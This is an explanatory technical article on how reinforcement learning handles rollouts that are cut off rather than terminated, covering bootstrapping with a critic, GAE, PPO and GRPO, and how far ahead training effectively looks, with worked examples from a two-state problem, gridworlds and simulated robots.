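# Bootstrapping a value estimate where a rollout is cut off, and how far ahead reinforcement learning makes an agent look

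## Rollouts, value estimates and the two ways a rollout can end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a conversation. After each stretch of acting, called a rollout, an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because researchers and their computers have limited time, rollouts very often end at a fixed number of steps, turns or words rather than at a natural stopping point. The algorithm then has to fill in a number for the reward that would have followed. Using zero trains the agent as if nothing came after the limit, while using an estimate trains it partly on predicted consequences that the rollout never reached. This difference matters for a claim made in discussions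 of AI safety, that reinforcement learning only pushes a model to care about what happens before its episode ends.

### States, rewards and the critic

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for reinforcement-learning environments, gives the example of a racing game in which a car has to complete a set number of laps as fast as it can. This example can illustrate all the definitions.

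At every step, the program driving the car receives the state, $s$, a description of things such as the car's position, its speed and the bend ahead. The program picks an action, $a$, such as braking or steering left, and the environment returns a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$. In this example, the reward is the number of metres of track the car covers in that step. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In modern systems it is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

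A single reward is poor evidence about the action just before it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the reward may come from a series of earlier actions: a car that covers a lot of ground on the straight owes it partly to how it took the last corner. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of rewards from a given step on, in which every step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

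$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a metre covered 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a metre covered now. Pardo and colleagues treat the discount as part of the objective, where it keeps the sum finite in a task without an end. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aim to maximise the undiscounted total, and use $\gamma$ to give distant rewards less weight because those rewards make the training signal noisy. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and distant consequences count for less.

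The critic is a learned function $V(s)$ that predicts the return from a state $s$ if the agent keeps following its current policy. A car in good shape on an open straight should get a high value, and a car sliding towards a wall should get one near zero. The critic is usually a neural network too, and it learns by regression. For each state the agent visited, the algorithm moves $V(s)$ towards the return that followed.

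The value estimate $V(s)$ serves mainly as a baseline. The return after an action depends on that action, but also on luck and on the other actions around it. Subtracting $V(s)$ removes the part of the return that the state alone predicts. The remainder is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out, or is predicted to turn out, than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The methods discussed below all raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of actions with a negative one.

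### Termination and truncation

Suppose the run stops as the car crosses the line at the end of the last lap. If the race is over, the agent can earn no more reward, and the ending is called a termination because it is part of the task. The experimenter might instead have stopped the run to save time, when the race could have continued and the agent could still have earned reward. An ending imposed from outside the task in this way is called a truncation.

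Towers and colleagues describe termination as depending on the state (the agent has succeeded or failed) and truncation as depending on time. This is a good first approximation, but *Handling Time Limits*, in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation, counts a time limit as termination when it is inherent to the environment. For example, a contest to drive as far as possible in sixty seconds ends at sixty seconds. The document also counts a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation, although no time limit is involved. So the test is whether the agent could still have earned reward in the task as its designer intended it.

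The two endings lead to different training targets. The simplest target for the critic is the one-step target $y$, the number towards which the algorithm moves $V(s)$ after a single observed step. Pardo and colleagues give it for a task with no time limit of its own:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{at a truncation, and at every ordinary step} \end{cases}$$

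The two endings differ only in whether the code multiplies $V(s')$ by 0 or by 1. This is easy to get wrong, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many implementations treated both endings alike.

A made-up example illustrates how much the switch matters. On the last step before the line, the driver can either stay on full throttle or brake. Full throttle covers 10 metres but leaves the car heading for the wall at the next corner, while braking covers 8 metres and leaves the car in control. In this example, the critic gives the car a value of 0 if it is heading for the wall and 100 if it is in control, and $\gamma = 0.99$.

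| Last action | Target if the line is a termination | Target if the line is a truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 10 | 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 |
| Brake | 8 | 8 + 0.99 × 100 = 107 |

If the current policy picks each action half the time, the baseline under termination is 9. Full throttle then has an advantage of +1 and braking −1, so training pushes the policy towards the throttle. Under truncation the baseline is 58.5. Full throttle then has an advantage of −48.5 and braking +48.5, so training pushes the policy strongly towards braking. Towers and colleagues likewise argue that if the race terminates at the line, a crash just beyond it doesn't matter, because it will never happen. If the run is only truncated there, the agent has an incentive to drive as if it would keep racing, giving up some reward within the run to do so.

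The 8 and the 10 in the table were observed, but the 100 is a prediction, because the car did not go past the line in this rollout. Using the critic's own output in place of unobserved reward is called bootstrapping. An ordinary step in the middle of a rollout also uses $r + \gamma V(s')$, but there the rollout continues, and the rewards that follow can correct $V(s')$. After a cutoff there are no further rewards to correct it, so the algorithm has to rely on the critic's prediction.

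If the car has often passed that corner in the middle of other rollouts and driven on, the prediction of 100 is based on metres it actually covered afterwards. But if no rollout has ever continued from such a state, the critic is extrapolating, and the update uses whatever value it produces. Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping at a time limit works only with reliable predictions. They recommend randomizing the starting states, since short rollouts from one fixed start may never reach large parts of the state space.

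When a task has a real time limit, the value of a state also depends on how much time is left. Halfway round the last lap, the car's future is worth much less than it was at the same spot on the first lap. If the state includes neither the lap count nor the remaining time, the critic can't distinguish the two situations and learns something like an average of their values. This is why both Pardo and colleagues and the Farama Foundation recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input when the limit is part of the task.

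### Generalized advantage estimation

The one-step target gives a one-step estimate of the advantage. Subtract the baseline from the target and the result is the one-step error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The average of $\delta_t$ is the true (discounted) advantage of the action if the critic is exactly right, but any error in its estimate for $s_{t+1}$ directly affects the policy's update. The obvious remedy is to use more real rewards before relying on the critic's prediction. With two rewards, the estimate is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_t)$, which equals $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1}$ because the two $V(s_{t+1})$ terms cancel. The same method extends to three or more steps. Using more steps reduces the effect of the critic's errors but adds noise from everything else that happens during those steps.

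Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the weights, and the average simplifies to a sum of one-step errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only $\delta_t$ is left, and everything after the first reward comes from the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ all the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisy, but an inaccurate critic does not bias it. In the paper's experiments with simulated robots and pole-balancing, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

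The guarantee at $\lambda = 1$ assumes that the sum runs on to a real end. In a rollout cut off at step $T$, the last term is $\delta_{T-1}$, which contains $V(s_T)$, and no later term cancels it. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is the discounted reward observed up to the cutoff, plus the discounted prediction at the edge, minus the baseline:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{j-t} r_j + \gamma^{T-t}\,V(s_T) - V(s_t).$$

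So $\lambda$ controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic inside the rollout. Only a different boundary rule (the choice of what the algorithm puts after the last step) can remove the critic's prediction where the rollout is cut off.

A lower $\lambda$ reduces the direct effect of the final prediction, $V(s_T)$, on the estimates for early actions. For an action 50 steps before the cutoff, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight on $V(s_T)$ in the sum of errors is about 0.61 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.05 at $\lambda = 0.95$. But $V(s_T)$ can still affect the estimate indirectly, because a lower $\lambda$ makes the estimate rely more on $V$ at states in the middle of the rollout. If the critic's own training targets also end in $V(s_T)$, those middle values already reflect the predicted future past the cutoff.

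### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm that uses a critic in this way. It comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each action the algorithm takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

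With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops earning credit once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before, which keeps any single update from going too far. The advantage is GAE, stopped at the end of the data:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-1-t}\,\delta_{T-1}.$$

(The paper prints the last exponent as $T-t+1$, which is evidently a mistake.) In the paper's version, the agent runs for $T$ steps, where $T$ is much shorter than an episode, and then the algorithm makes an update. Most of these rollouts end before the race does, so $V(s_T)$ estimates the reward still to come. For a language model, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. They set the value after the last step of a rollout to zero.

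Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps nearly the same objective and drops the critic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, describes it as inspired by PPO, with a very similar loss but no learned value function. The method first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, which gives two reasons for the change. A critic is typically a second model about as large as the policy, so it costs a lot of memory and computation. And a language model usually gets its reward only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token before it. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores each one, and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

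$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of the others gets about −0.58. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. It also reports results for scoring each reasoning step separately, where a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that follow it.

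None of these GRPO formulas contains $V$. In the racing example, GRPO would start the car from the same grid many times and compare the total scores at the line. The corner beyond the line would affect the comparison only if the scoring rule included it. PPO with bootstrapping can take that corner into account even if the reward doesn't include it.

PPO and GRPO are both in current use, so what a critic adds past the cutoff still matters. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek's R1 model did well with GRPO, and that more recent critic-based methods have revived interest in them. In their comparison, which covered more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO often caught up as the number grew.

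### Three lengths and the effective horizon

How far ahead training looks depends on at least three lengths, so it can't be read off a single setting. These lengths can differ by a factor of a hundred in the same experiment. The four-legged walking robot in the 2015 GAE paper is an example. Its simulator took a step every 0.01 seconds, a run lasted at most 2,000 steps, and the best results came with $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.96$.

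| Length | What sets it | For the walking robot | What happens to a consequence further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout length | The cutoff, or an earlier termination | Up to 2,000 steps, 20 seconds | The boundary rule decides |
| Discount horizon | About $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps | 200 steps, 2 seconds | Its weight fades towards zero |
| Span of observed errors in GAE | About $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps | 22 steps, 0.22 seconds | The critic's prediction stands in for it |

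Only the cutoff is a sharp limit. A reward one discount horizon away still has about 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away, halfway through the robot's longest run, has under 1%. Long rollouts therefore don't prove that an agent was trained to look far ahead.

The robot's training took account of rewards beyond the 22-step span, or about a fifth of a second, because each $\delta$ in the sum contains the critic's prediction of the discounted return, which covers about the next two seconds. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend more on the critic's predictions of later rewards, whereas lowering $\gamma$ reduces the weight of those rewards. With $\gamma = 1$, the discount imposes no horizon. Some language-model training adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of each rollout, so that the observed outcome keeps some weight even in very long ones.

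Effective horizon here means how far past an action a consequence can lie and still change the update to that action. Other papers use the term for other quantities, such as the discount horizon. The effective horizon depends on all three lengths and on the boundary rule. Suppose an agent acts five steps before the cutoff. If the algorithm puts zero after the last step and doesn't use the critic elsewhere, nothing beyond those five steps can affect the update to that action. If it uses $V(s_T)$ instead of zero, consequences a discount horizon past the cutoff may also affect the update.

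Adding a value after the last step does not by itself make the horizon longer. If the critic in the racing example had also given 100 to the car heading for the wall, both targets would have risen by 99, the baseline would have risen with them, and the throttle would have kept its advantage of +1. The prediction changes what the agent learns only if it differs between the states that different actions lead to, and it carries information about later consequences only to the extent that the critic has acquired that information. A fixed penalty for running out of time also changes the update, but the designer sets it and it contains no forecast. The effect of a cutoff on the horizon therefore depends on what value is used after the last step and where that value comes from.

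## A two-state problem: how an estimate at the cutoff changes what is learned

A problem with only two states, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem, is enough to show what the boundary rule does. The agent starts every rollout in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can never leave, and every step there gives a reward of $-1$. The rollout stops after $T$ steps.

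Pardo and colleagues pose this only as a task with a real time limit, so the penalties for being in B stop when time runs out. The best plan is then to stay in A for $T-1$ steps and jump on the last one, which earns the reward of 1 without any of the penalties. To carry this out, the agent needs to see how much time is left. Without a clock, it has to treat every step in A alike, and with a limit of, say, ten steps, it does best to always stay in A.

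The same two-state problem has a different answer if the time limit is a truncation. The paper does not work out this case, but the arithmetic is short.

### The worth of a jump on the last step

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent is still in A with one step left before the cutoff. If the algorithm assigns zero value to everything after the cutoff, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so training pushes the agent towards jumping.

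Under truncation, jumping is worth $1 + \gamma V(B)$. B costs 1 on every step for ever, so a correct critic gives

$$V(B) = -1 - \gamma - \gamma^2 - \dots = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = -100,$$

and jumping is worth $1 - 99 = -98$.

Staying is worth $\gamma V(A)$, which depends on what the agent would do next. If it would always stay, $V(A)$ is 0 and jumping is worse by 98. Early in training the gap is much smaller, because an agent that jumps half the time will probably land in B soon anyway. Its $V(A)$ is about −97, and its advantages are −0.97 for jumping and +0.97 for staying. If the value after the cutoff is set to zero, the same agent's advantages on the last step are +0.5 for jumping and −0.5 for staying. So at first the two boundary rules push the agent in opposite directions with roughly similar strength. Under truncation, the gap widens as the agent jumps less often.

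### The discount has to leave the penalties some weight

With a correct critic, the worth of the jump is $1 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or $(1-2\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. This is positive only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2.

| $\gamma$ | Correct $V(B)$ | Jump on the last step, zero after the cutoff | Jump on the last step, correct critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.67 | +1 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −10 | +1 | −8 |
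| 0.99 | −100 | +1 | −98 |

The threshold comes from what the agent gains by postponing a jump by one step. It gives up a reward of 1 now, gets that reward one step later (worth $\gamma$), and avoids the penalty it would have received in B on that later step (also worth $\gamma$). The net gain is $2\gamma - 1$. When $\gamma > 1/2$, postponing increases the return whenever a later step is available. Under truncation there is always a later step, so the agent never jumps. Under termination, the agent postpones until the last step and jumps there.

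When the discount is below 1/2, postponing the jump never increases the return, so the agent should jump on the first step under either rule. Even a perfect critic at the cutoff then does not change the best behaviour. The effective horizon therefore depends on the discount as well as the boundary rule.

Predicting two steps past the cutoff is enough to change the decision here, although the full value of −100 adds up penalties over hundreds of steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first penalty in B lowers the return of a last-step jump from 1 to 0.01, and the second lowers it to −0.97.

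### How the critic could learn what B is worth

If the agent jumps on the last step, the rollout ends in B before the agent receives any reward there, so the critic can't learn about B from that rollout. The critic has to learn about B from rollouts in which the agent jumped earlier and then received penalties while trapped there.

Such rollouts are common at the start of training. If the agent jumps half the time and $T = 10$, about 99.8% of rollouts contain at least one step in B. Each such step gives the critic the target $-1 + \gamma V(B)$. Suppose $V(B)$ starts at 0 and every update moves it all the way to the target. It then goes to −1, −1.99, −2.97 and so on, and after $n$ updates it equals $-100(1 - 0.99^n)$. Two updates are enough to make the last-step jump look bad, and 69 take the critic halfway to −100. (A neural network usually moves only part of the way each time, so it would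 need more.)

Ten-step rollouts can teach the critic about penalties hundreds of steps away because the critic repeatedly adds one observed penalty to its own previous prediction, and the penalty in B is the same on the third step as on the three-hundredth. Targets with more observed rewards need fewer updates. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general guarantee that a target with $n$ observed rewards shrinks the worst-case error by a factor of $\gamma^n$ per update on average. In B, nine observed penalties move $V(B)$ from 0 to about −8.6 in one update.

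Now suppose $T = 1$. The agent always starts in A, takes one step, and the rollout stops. It may jump a million times, but it never receives a reward in B. If $V(B)$ started at 0 it has no reason to move, and a jump is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 1$, exactly as if the cutoff were the end. The code bootstraps and the effective horizon is still one step. (If the network happened to start with $V(B) = -3$, the agent would avoid the jump, but only by accident.)

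Starting rollouts from random states, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, would fix this. If some of the one-step rollouts start in B, the critic trains on the target $-1 + \gamma V(B)$, and repeated updates move $V(B)$ towards −100. The agent then avoids the jump because of penalties up to hundreds of steps away, although no rollout was longer than one step.

Once training has succeeded, the critic also gets little new evidence about B, because an agent that has learned to stay rarely goes there. If the agent still jumps 1% of the time, about 9% of ten-step rollouts contain a step in B, which is probably plenty for a two-state problem. In a large task, the critic could become unreliable about the states that a good policy avoids.

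When the critic is unreliable, bootstrapping from its estimate at a cutoff can work worse than using zero, even though bootstrapping is the theoretically correct rule. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that operates smartphone apps, trained with PPO using $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ on attempts of up to 32 steps. When an external event such as a system crash cut an attempt short, putting zero after the last step gave faster learning and a higher final success rate than using the critic's estimate. The paper's explanation is that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable prediction. This is a single comparison, apparently on only eight tasks, so it doesn't show that zero is better in general.

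Zero is pessimistic in that case because returns lie between 0 and 1, but in the Last Moment problem it is the most optimistic value B could have. Whether a zero makes the future look better or worse than it is depends on the task's rewards. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), on robots that handle objects, calls the pessimistic error truncation bias. If the evaluation assumes that a robot which ran out of time would never have reached its goal, it underestimates the robot's policy.

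### From the cutoff back to earlier actions

The sum for the last step is a special case of a formula for every step. The full return from step $t$ splits at the cutoff:

$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{j-t} r_j + \gamma^{T-t} G_T.$$

The rollout contains the rewards in the first part but not $G_T$, the return from the cutoff on. The average of $G_T$, for an agent that is in $s_T$ and keeps following its current policy, is by definition the true value of that state, $V^\pi(s_T)$. Taking averages on both sides gives the formula on which Pardo and colleagues base their method:

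$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{j-t} r_j + \gamma^{T-t}\, V^\pi(s_T)\Big].$$

The position of the cutoff no longer matters. With the correct $V(B)$, a jump is worth −98 whether the agent makes it on the last step or 50 steps earlier.

This also determines the effective horizon. A reward $k$ steps after an action has weight $\gamma^k$ if it comes before the cutoff. A reward past the cutoff also has weight $\gamma^k$ if the algorithm uses the critic's estimate there and the critic has learned to predict that reward. It has no weight if the algorithm uses zero as the value at the cutoff, or if the critic has learned nothing about the reward.

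In practice the algorithm has only the critic's estimate. If $V(s_T)$ is wrong by $e$, then at $\lambda = 1$ the estimate for an action at step $t$ is wrong by $\gamma^{T-t} e$. Suppose the critic still has $V(B) = 0$, an error of 100. A jump on the last step then looks 99 better than it is. A jump with five steps to go looks about 95 better than it is, but the rollout contains four real penalties, so the estimate is −2.9, which has the right sign. With this critic, the sign is wrong only for jumps on the last two steps, where the estimates are +1 and +0.01.

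When $\lambda$ is below 1, such an error's direct weight in the estimate for step $t$ shrinks to $\gamma^{T-t}\lambda^{T-1-t}$. On the last step, $t = T-1$, the exponent of $\lambda$ is zero, so lowering $\lambda$ doesn't reduce the weight.

The predicted future can also reach earlier actions through the critic's estimates in the middle of the rollout, and in this problem it does so in full. If the agent otherwise stays in A, so that $V(A) = 0$, and the critic is correct, the one-step error of the jump is $1 - 99 - 0 = -98$. The error on every later step in B is $-1 - 99 + 100 = 0$. Only the jump's error is nonzero, so $\lambda$ makes no difference to the result.

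If instead $V(B) = 0$, the first term is +1 and each later step contributes −1, with less weight on later steps when $\lambda$ is below 1. For a jump 100 steps before the cutoff, the estimate is about −61 at $\lambda = 1$ and −15 at $\lambda = 0.95$.

The fading is much stronger in long answers from language models. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that at a fixed $\lambda$, the weight on the final one-step error shrinks exponentially with answer length, so critic errors can dominate the update to early tokens. At $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 1$, the final error has a weight of about 0.00004 in the update to the first token of a 1,000-token answer. They set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, with $\alpha = 0.4$, which keeps the weight near 0.08 at any length.

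### The critic's own training target

The critic's estimates are used throughout the rollout, so the targets it was trained on matter more than the single value at the end. The same rule for handling the cutoff often determines both. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) notes that the official PPO code computes the critic's target by adding the old value estimate to the advantage. Whatever value the code uses after the last step to compute the advantage therefore also becomes part of the critic's target.

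Suppose the code puts zero there, and that one visit to B in ten falls on the last step of a rollout. The target is −1 on those visits and $-1 + \gamma V(B)$ on the other nine. A critic without a clock can't tell the visits apart, so it settles on an average:

$$V(B) = -1 + 0.9\,\gamma\,V(B), \qquad V(B) = -\frac{1}{1 - 0.891} \approx -9.2.$$

The zeros act as an extra discount. The critic behaves as if $\gamma$ were 0.891, with a horizon of about 9 steps instead of 100. The error affects every estimate for B, including those far from any cutoff. Pardo and colleagues describe the same effect, noting that a time limit looks like a random chance of ending at any step if the agent can't see the time.

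Putting the critic's estimate back at the end of the rollout would do little to fix this, because that estimate comes from the same critic. For a jump 50 steps before the cutoff, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the right answer is −98. A correct critic with a wrong zero after the last step gives about −93, while the critic that learned −9.2, with its own value at the end, gives about −22.

In the original problem, even −9.2 is enough to discourage the jump. A delayed trap would be worse. Suppose a jump leads through 15 harmless states before reaching B, while rollouts last ten steps and start in random states. If the critic fits only the rewards before each cutoff, it gives the first harmless state a value of 0, because no ten-step rollout from there reaches a penalty. A jump on the last step then looks worth +1.

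With bootstrapped targets, rollouts that start near the trap give the later harmless states a negative value. Rollouts that start further back end in those states, so their targets include that value. The first harmless state eventually gets about −86, and the jump is worth about −84. One-step targets with zeros at the cutoffs give a result in between. Some of the penalty reaches earlier states because the same state is sometimes at the edge of a rollout and sometimes in the middle, but if one visit in ten is at the edge, the value is only −1.6.

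Bootstrapped targets also have a weakness, because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. A critic with $V(B) = 0$ misses its one-step target by only 1, although the value is wrong by 100. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that this is the worst case. When the largest one-step error is $C$, the value error can be as large as $C/(1-\gamma)$ but no larger.

Qi and colleagues saw something similar while training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 mathematics problems. When the critic's targets included its own earlier predictions, it soon fitted them almost perfectly, but policy training remained unstable. Fitting the critic to the final reward instead made training more stable. This is only possible when the answer is finished and has received its reward. If a rollout is cut off mid-task, even a $\lambda = 1$ target must end in either a prediction or a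 zero.

### A future that never happens

After a last-step jump, the environment resets and the agent is back in A. The penalties that made the jump look bad never arrive.

The agent with the correct critic therefore gives up a real reward to avoid a penalty it would not have received in that rollout. Over 1,000 rollouts, an agent that always jumps on the last step collects a total reward of 1,000, while one that always stays collects 0. The second agent would look worse on a chart of reward per rollout, although it has the better policy for the task without a limit.

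The −100 is still based on real penalties, which the agent received in other rollouts where it was in B before the limit. All the reward in this training comes from inside rollouts, but the update to an action depends on what would follow after its own rollout stops. Pardo and colleagues also test the method in a gridworld and on simulated robots, where the critic must learn far more than one number.

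Resets also make it easy to bootstrap from the wrong state by mistake. After the jump, the next state in memory is A, the start of the next rollout. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on fast code for these calculations, warns that the value stored there belongs to the next episode and can't be used for the continuation, so the code has to supply the right value separately. With the wrong value, the jump is worth $1 + \gamma V(A)$, which is +1 for an agent that otherwise stays. The code would appear to bootstrap, but the agent would learn to jump at the last step, just as it would if the value after the cutoff were set to zero.

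In other cases the predicted continuation does happen. After each update, the official PPO code carries on from the same state. With 100 steps per update, an agent that jumped on step 100 would start paying for it on step 101. Those penalties come too late for the update to the jump itself, which had to use the prediction, but they can correct the critic for later updates. (Some environments also keep their state when a new episode starts, which raises further questions.)

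According to the ICLR Blog Track post, the same code uses no value estimate at the environment's own time limit, although intuitively it should. The post's own version copies this omission to stay faithful to the original. With a 500-step limit and 100 steps per update, the code would bootstrap at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 but use zero at step 500. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, calls bootstrapping at time limits standard practice for off-policy methods, which learn from stored data that older policies collected. Finding out which rule an experiment used requires checking how its code handles each kind of cutoff.

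Instead of predicting the continuation, one can observe it by letting rollouts run past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this, choosing the number of extra steps so that the discounted reward still missing stays below a set tolerance. If the largest reward or penalty per step is $r_{\max}$, then after $k$ extra steps at most $r_{\max}\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ is missing. For B at $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 extra steps to bring this below 1. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses the same reasoning in a proof, with a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a logarithm that grows as the tolerance shrinks. At $\gamma = 1$ no number of extra steps is enough, and a critic that bootstraps in B would keep lowering its estimate and never converge.

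## Gridworlds and simulated robots trained on short rollouts

The two-state problem can be solved by hand, but in larger tasks the critic has to learn its values from experience, and its errors could easily hide the effect of the boundary rule. In 2018, Pardo and colleagues tested for this effect by training agents on the same task with the same algorithm. Some agents treated the value after a timeout as zero, while others used the critic's estimate, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

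### Two goals and a three-step limit

The simplest test is a grid with a goal worth 50 in the top-right corner and a goal worth 20 in the bottom-left corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying in place gives 0. A rollout starts in a random cell and stops after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a goal. The agents use tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of values for each action in each cell and updates them with one-step targets. The table serves as the critic. The discount factor is 0.99.

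The agent that assumed a value of zero after the timeout learned to head for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough steps left to reach it. The agent that used its value estimate there learned to head for the goal worth 50 from every cell. Rollouts that start next to that goal give the neighbouring cells a value of 49, and bootstrapping then carries this information across the grid over successive rollouts.

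The paper also gives a formula for the first agent's values. Away from the goals, about one visit in three to a cell falls on the last step, where the target is just the cost of the move:

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-1 + 0.99 \max v(s')\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66 \max v(s').$$

The zeros therefore act as an extra discount, as they did in the two-state problem, and here the discount drops from 0.99 to 0.66. Take a cell two steps from the 20 and six steps from the 50. The formula and its counterpart without the zeros give these values:

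| Value used after the timeout | Heading for the 20 | Heading for the 50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.5 | 3.6 | The 20 |
| The table's own estimate | 17.8 | 41.7 | The 50 |

The first agent values a cell four steps from the 50 at about 12, although no rollout that starts there can reach it in time. Pardo and colleagues describe this as value leaking to states that are out of reach. As with the delayed trap, the leak occurs because the algorithm still bootstraps in the middle of a rollout. So a zero at the cutoff does not by itself limit the effective horizon to the length of the rollout. Methods that use only complete returns don't have this leak.

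A third agent had a separate table for each number of remaining steps, which removed the leak. It went to the nearest goal if it had enough steps left to reach it, and otherwise stayed where it was.

### Hopper, Walker2d and the cube pusher

The robot experiments use PPO, with ten random seeds for each version and $\gamma = 0.99$. Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, and Walker2d has two. Both earn reward for moving forward, and an episode terminates if the robot falls. To add bootstrapping, Pardo and colleagues removed the software layer that treated timeouts as terminations, and made one change to the advantage calculation so that it used the value of the last state unless the robot had fallen.

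The robots trained on rollouts of 300 steps and were tested for up to a million. The version with bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO on both robots. The paper's learning curves show the discounted sum of reward in these tests. If the discount is 0.99, as in training, the first 300 steps carry about 95% of the weight, so the gap between the curves mostly reflects how well the robots moved early in the test and depends little on how long they stayed up.

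A separate result gives better evidence about endurance: a Hopper agent trained with bootstrapping on rollouts of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The paper reports that a million steps is two hours of simulated time, so each training rollout lasted about a second and a half.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount horizon is 100 steps and a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent was not trained to look a million steps ahead. Hopping is a cycle, and a robot that always lands ready to make another good hop will never fall. A horizon of a few hops may be enough to learn this. Bootstrapping gives the agent a reason to land well even on step 200, when the rollout is about to stop.

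The third task has no natural ending. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. Each time the cube reaches the target, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random position. Training rollouts lasted 50 steps, which is usually long enough to reach one target, and tests lasted 1,000 steps. Pardo and colleagues report that the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets per test than standard PPO did.

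The extra discount from the zeros roughly explains why. If one visit in 50 falls on a timeout and the critic can't see the clock, one-step targets would make it behave as if $\gamma$ were about 0.97. A reward 50 steps away would then have a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.61. PPO mixes in longer estimates, so the real figures will differ. On the 300-step rollouts of the walking tasks, the horizon shrinks only from 100 steps to 75 by the same calculation.

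### Agents that can see the clock

Pardo and colleagues also trained agents on tasks that really do end at the time limit. These agents get the remaining time as an extra input, and the algorithm sets the value after the last step to zero. In a 300-step version of Hopper, the agent learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. This final move, which they call a "photo finish", gains a little extra distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

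| Hopper agent | Value after the timeout | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the remaining time, 300 steps | Zero | Dives forward at the end |
| Doesn't see it, 300 steps | Zero | Doesn't learn the dive |
| Doesn't see it, 200 steps | Critic's estimate | Learns to hop for at least a million steps |

Standard PPO is in the second row. Like the agent in the Last Moment problem, it needs a clock, or something that works as one, to change its behaviour near the end. For a robot, the forward distance it has covered could work as a clock.

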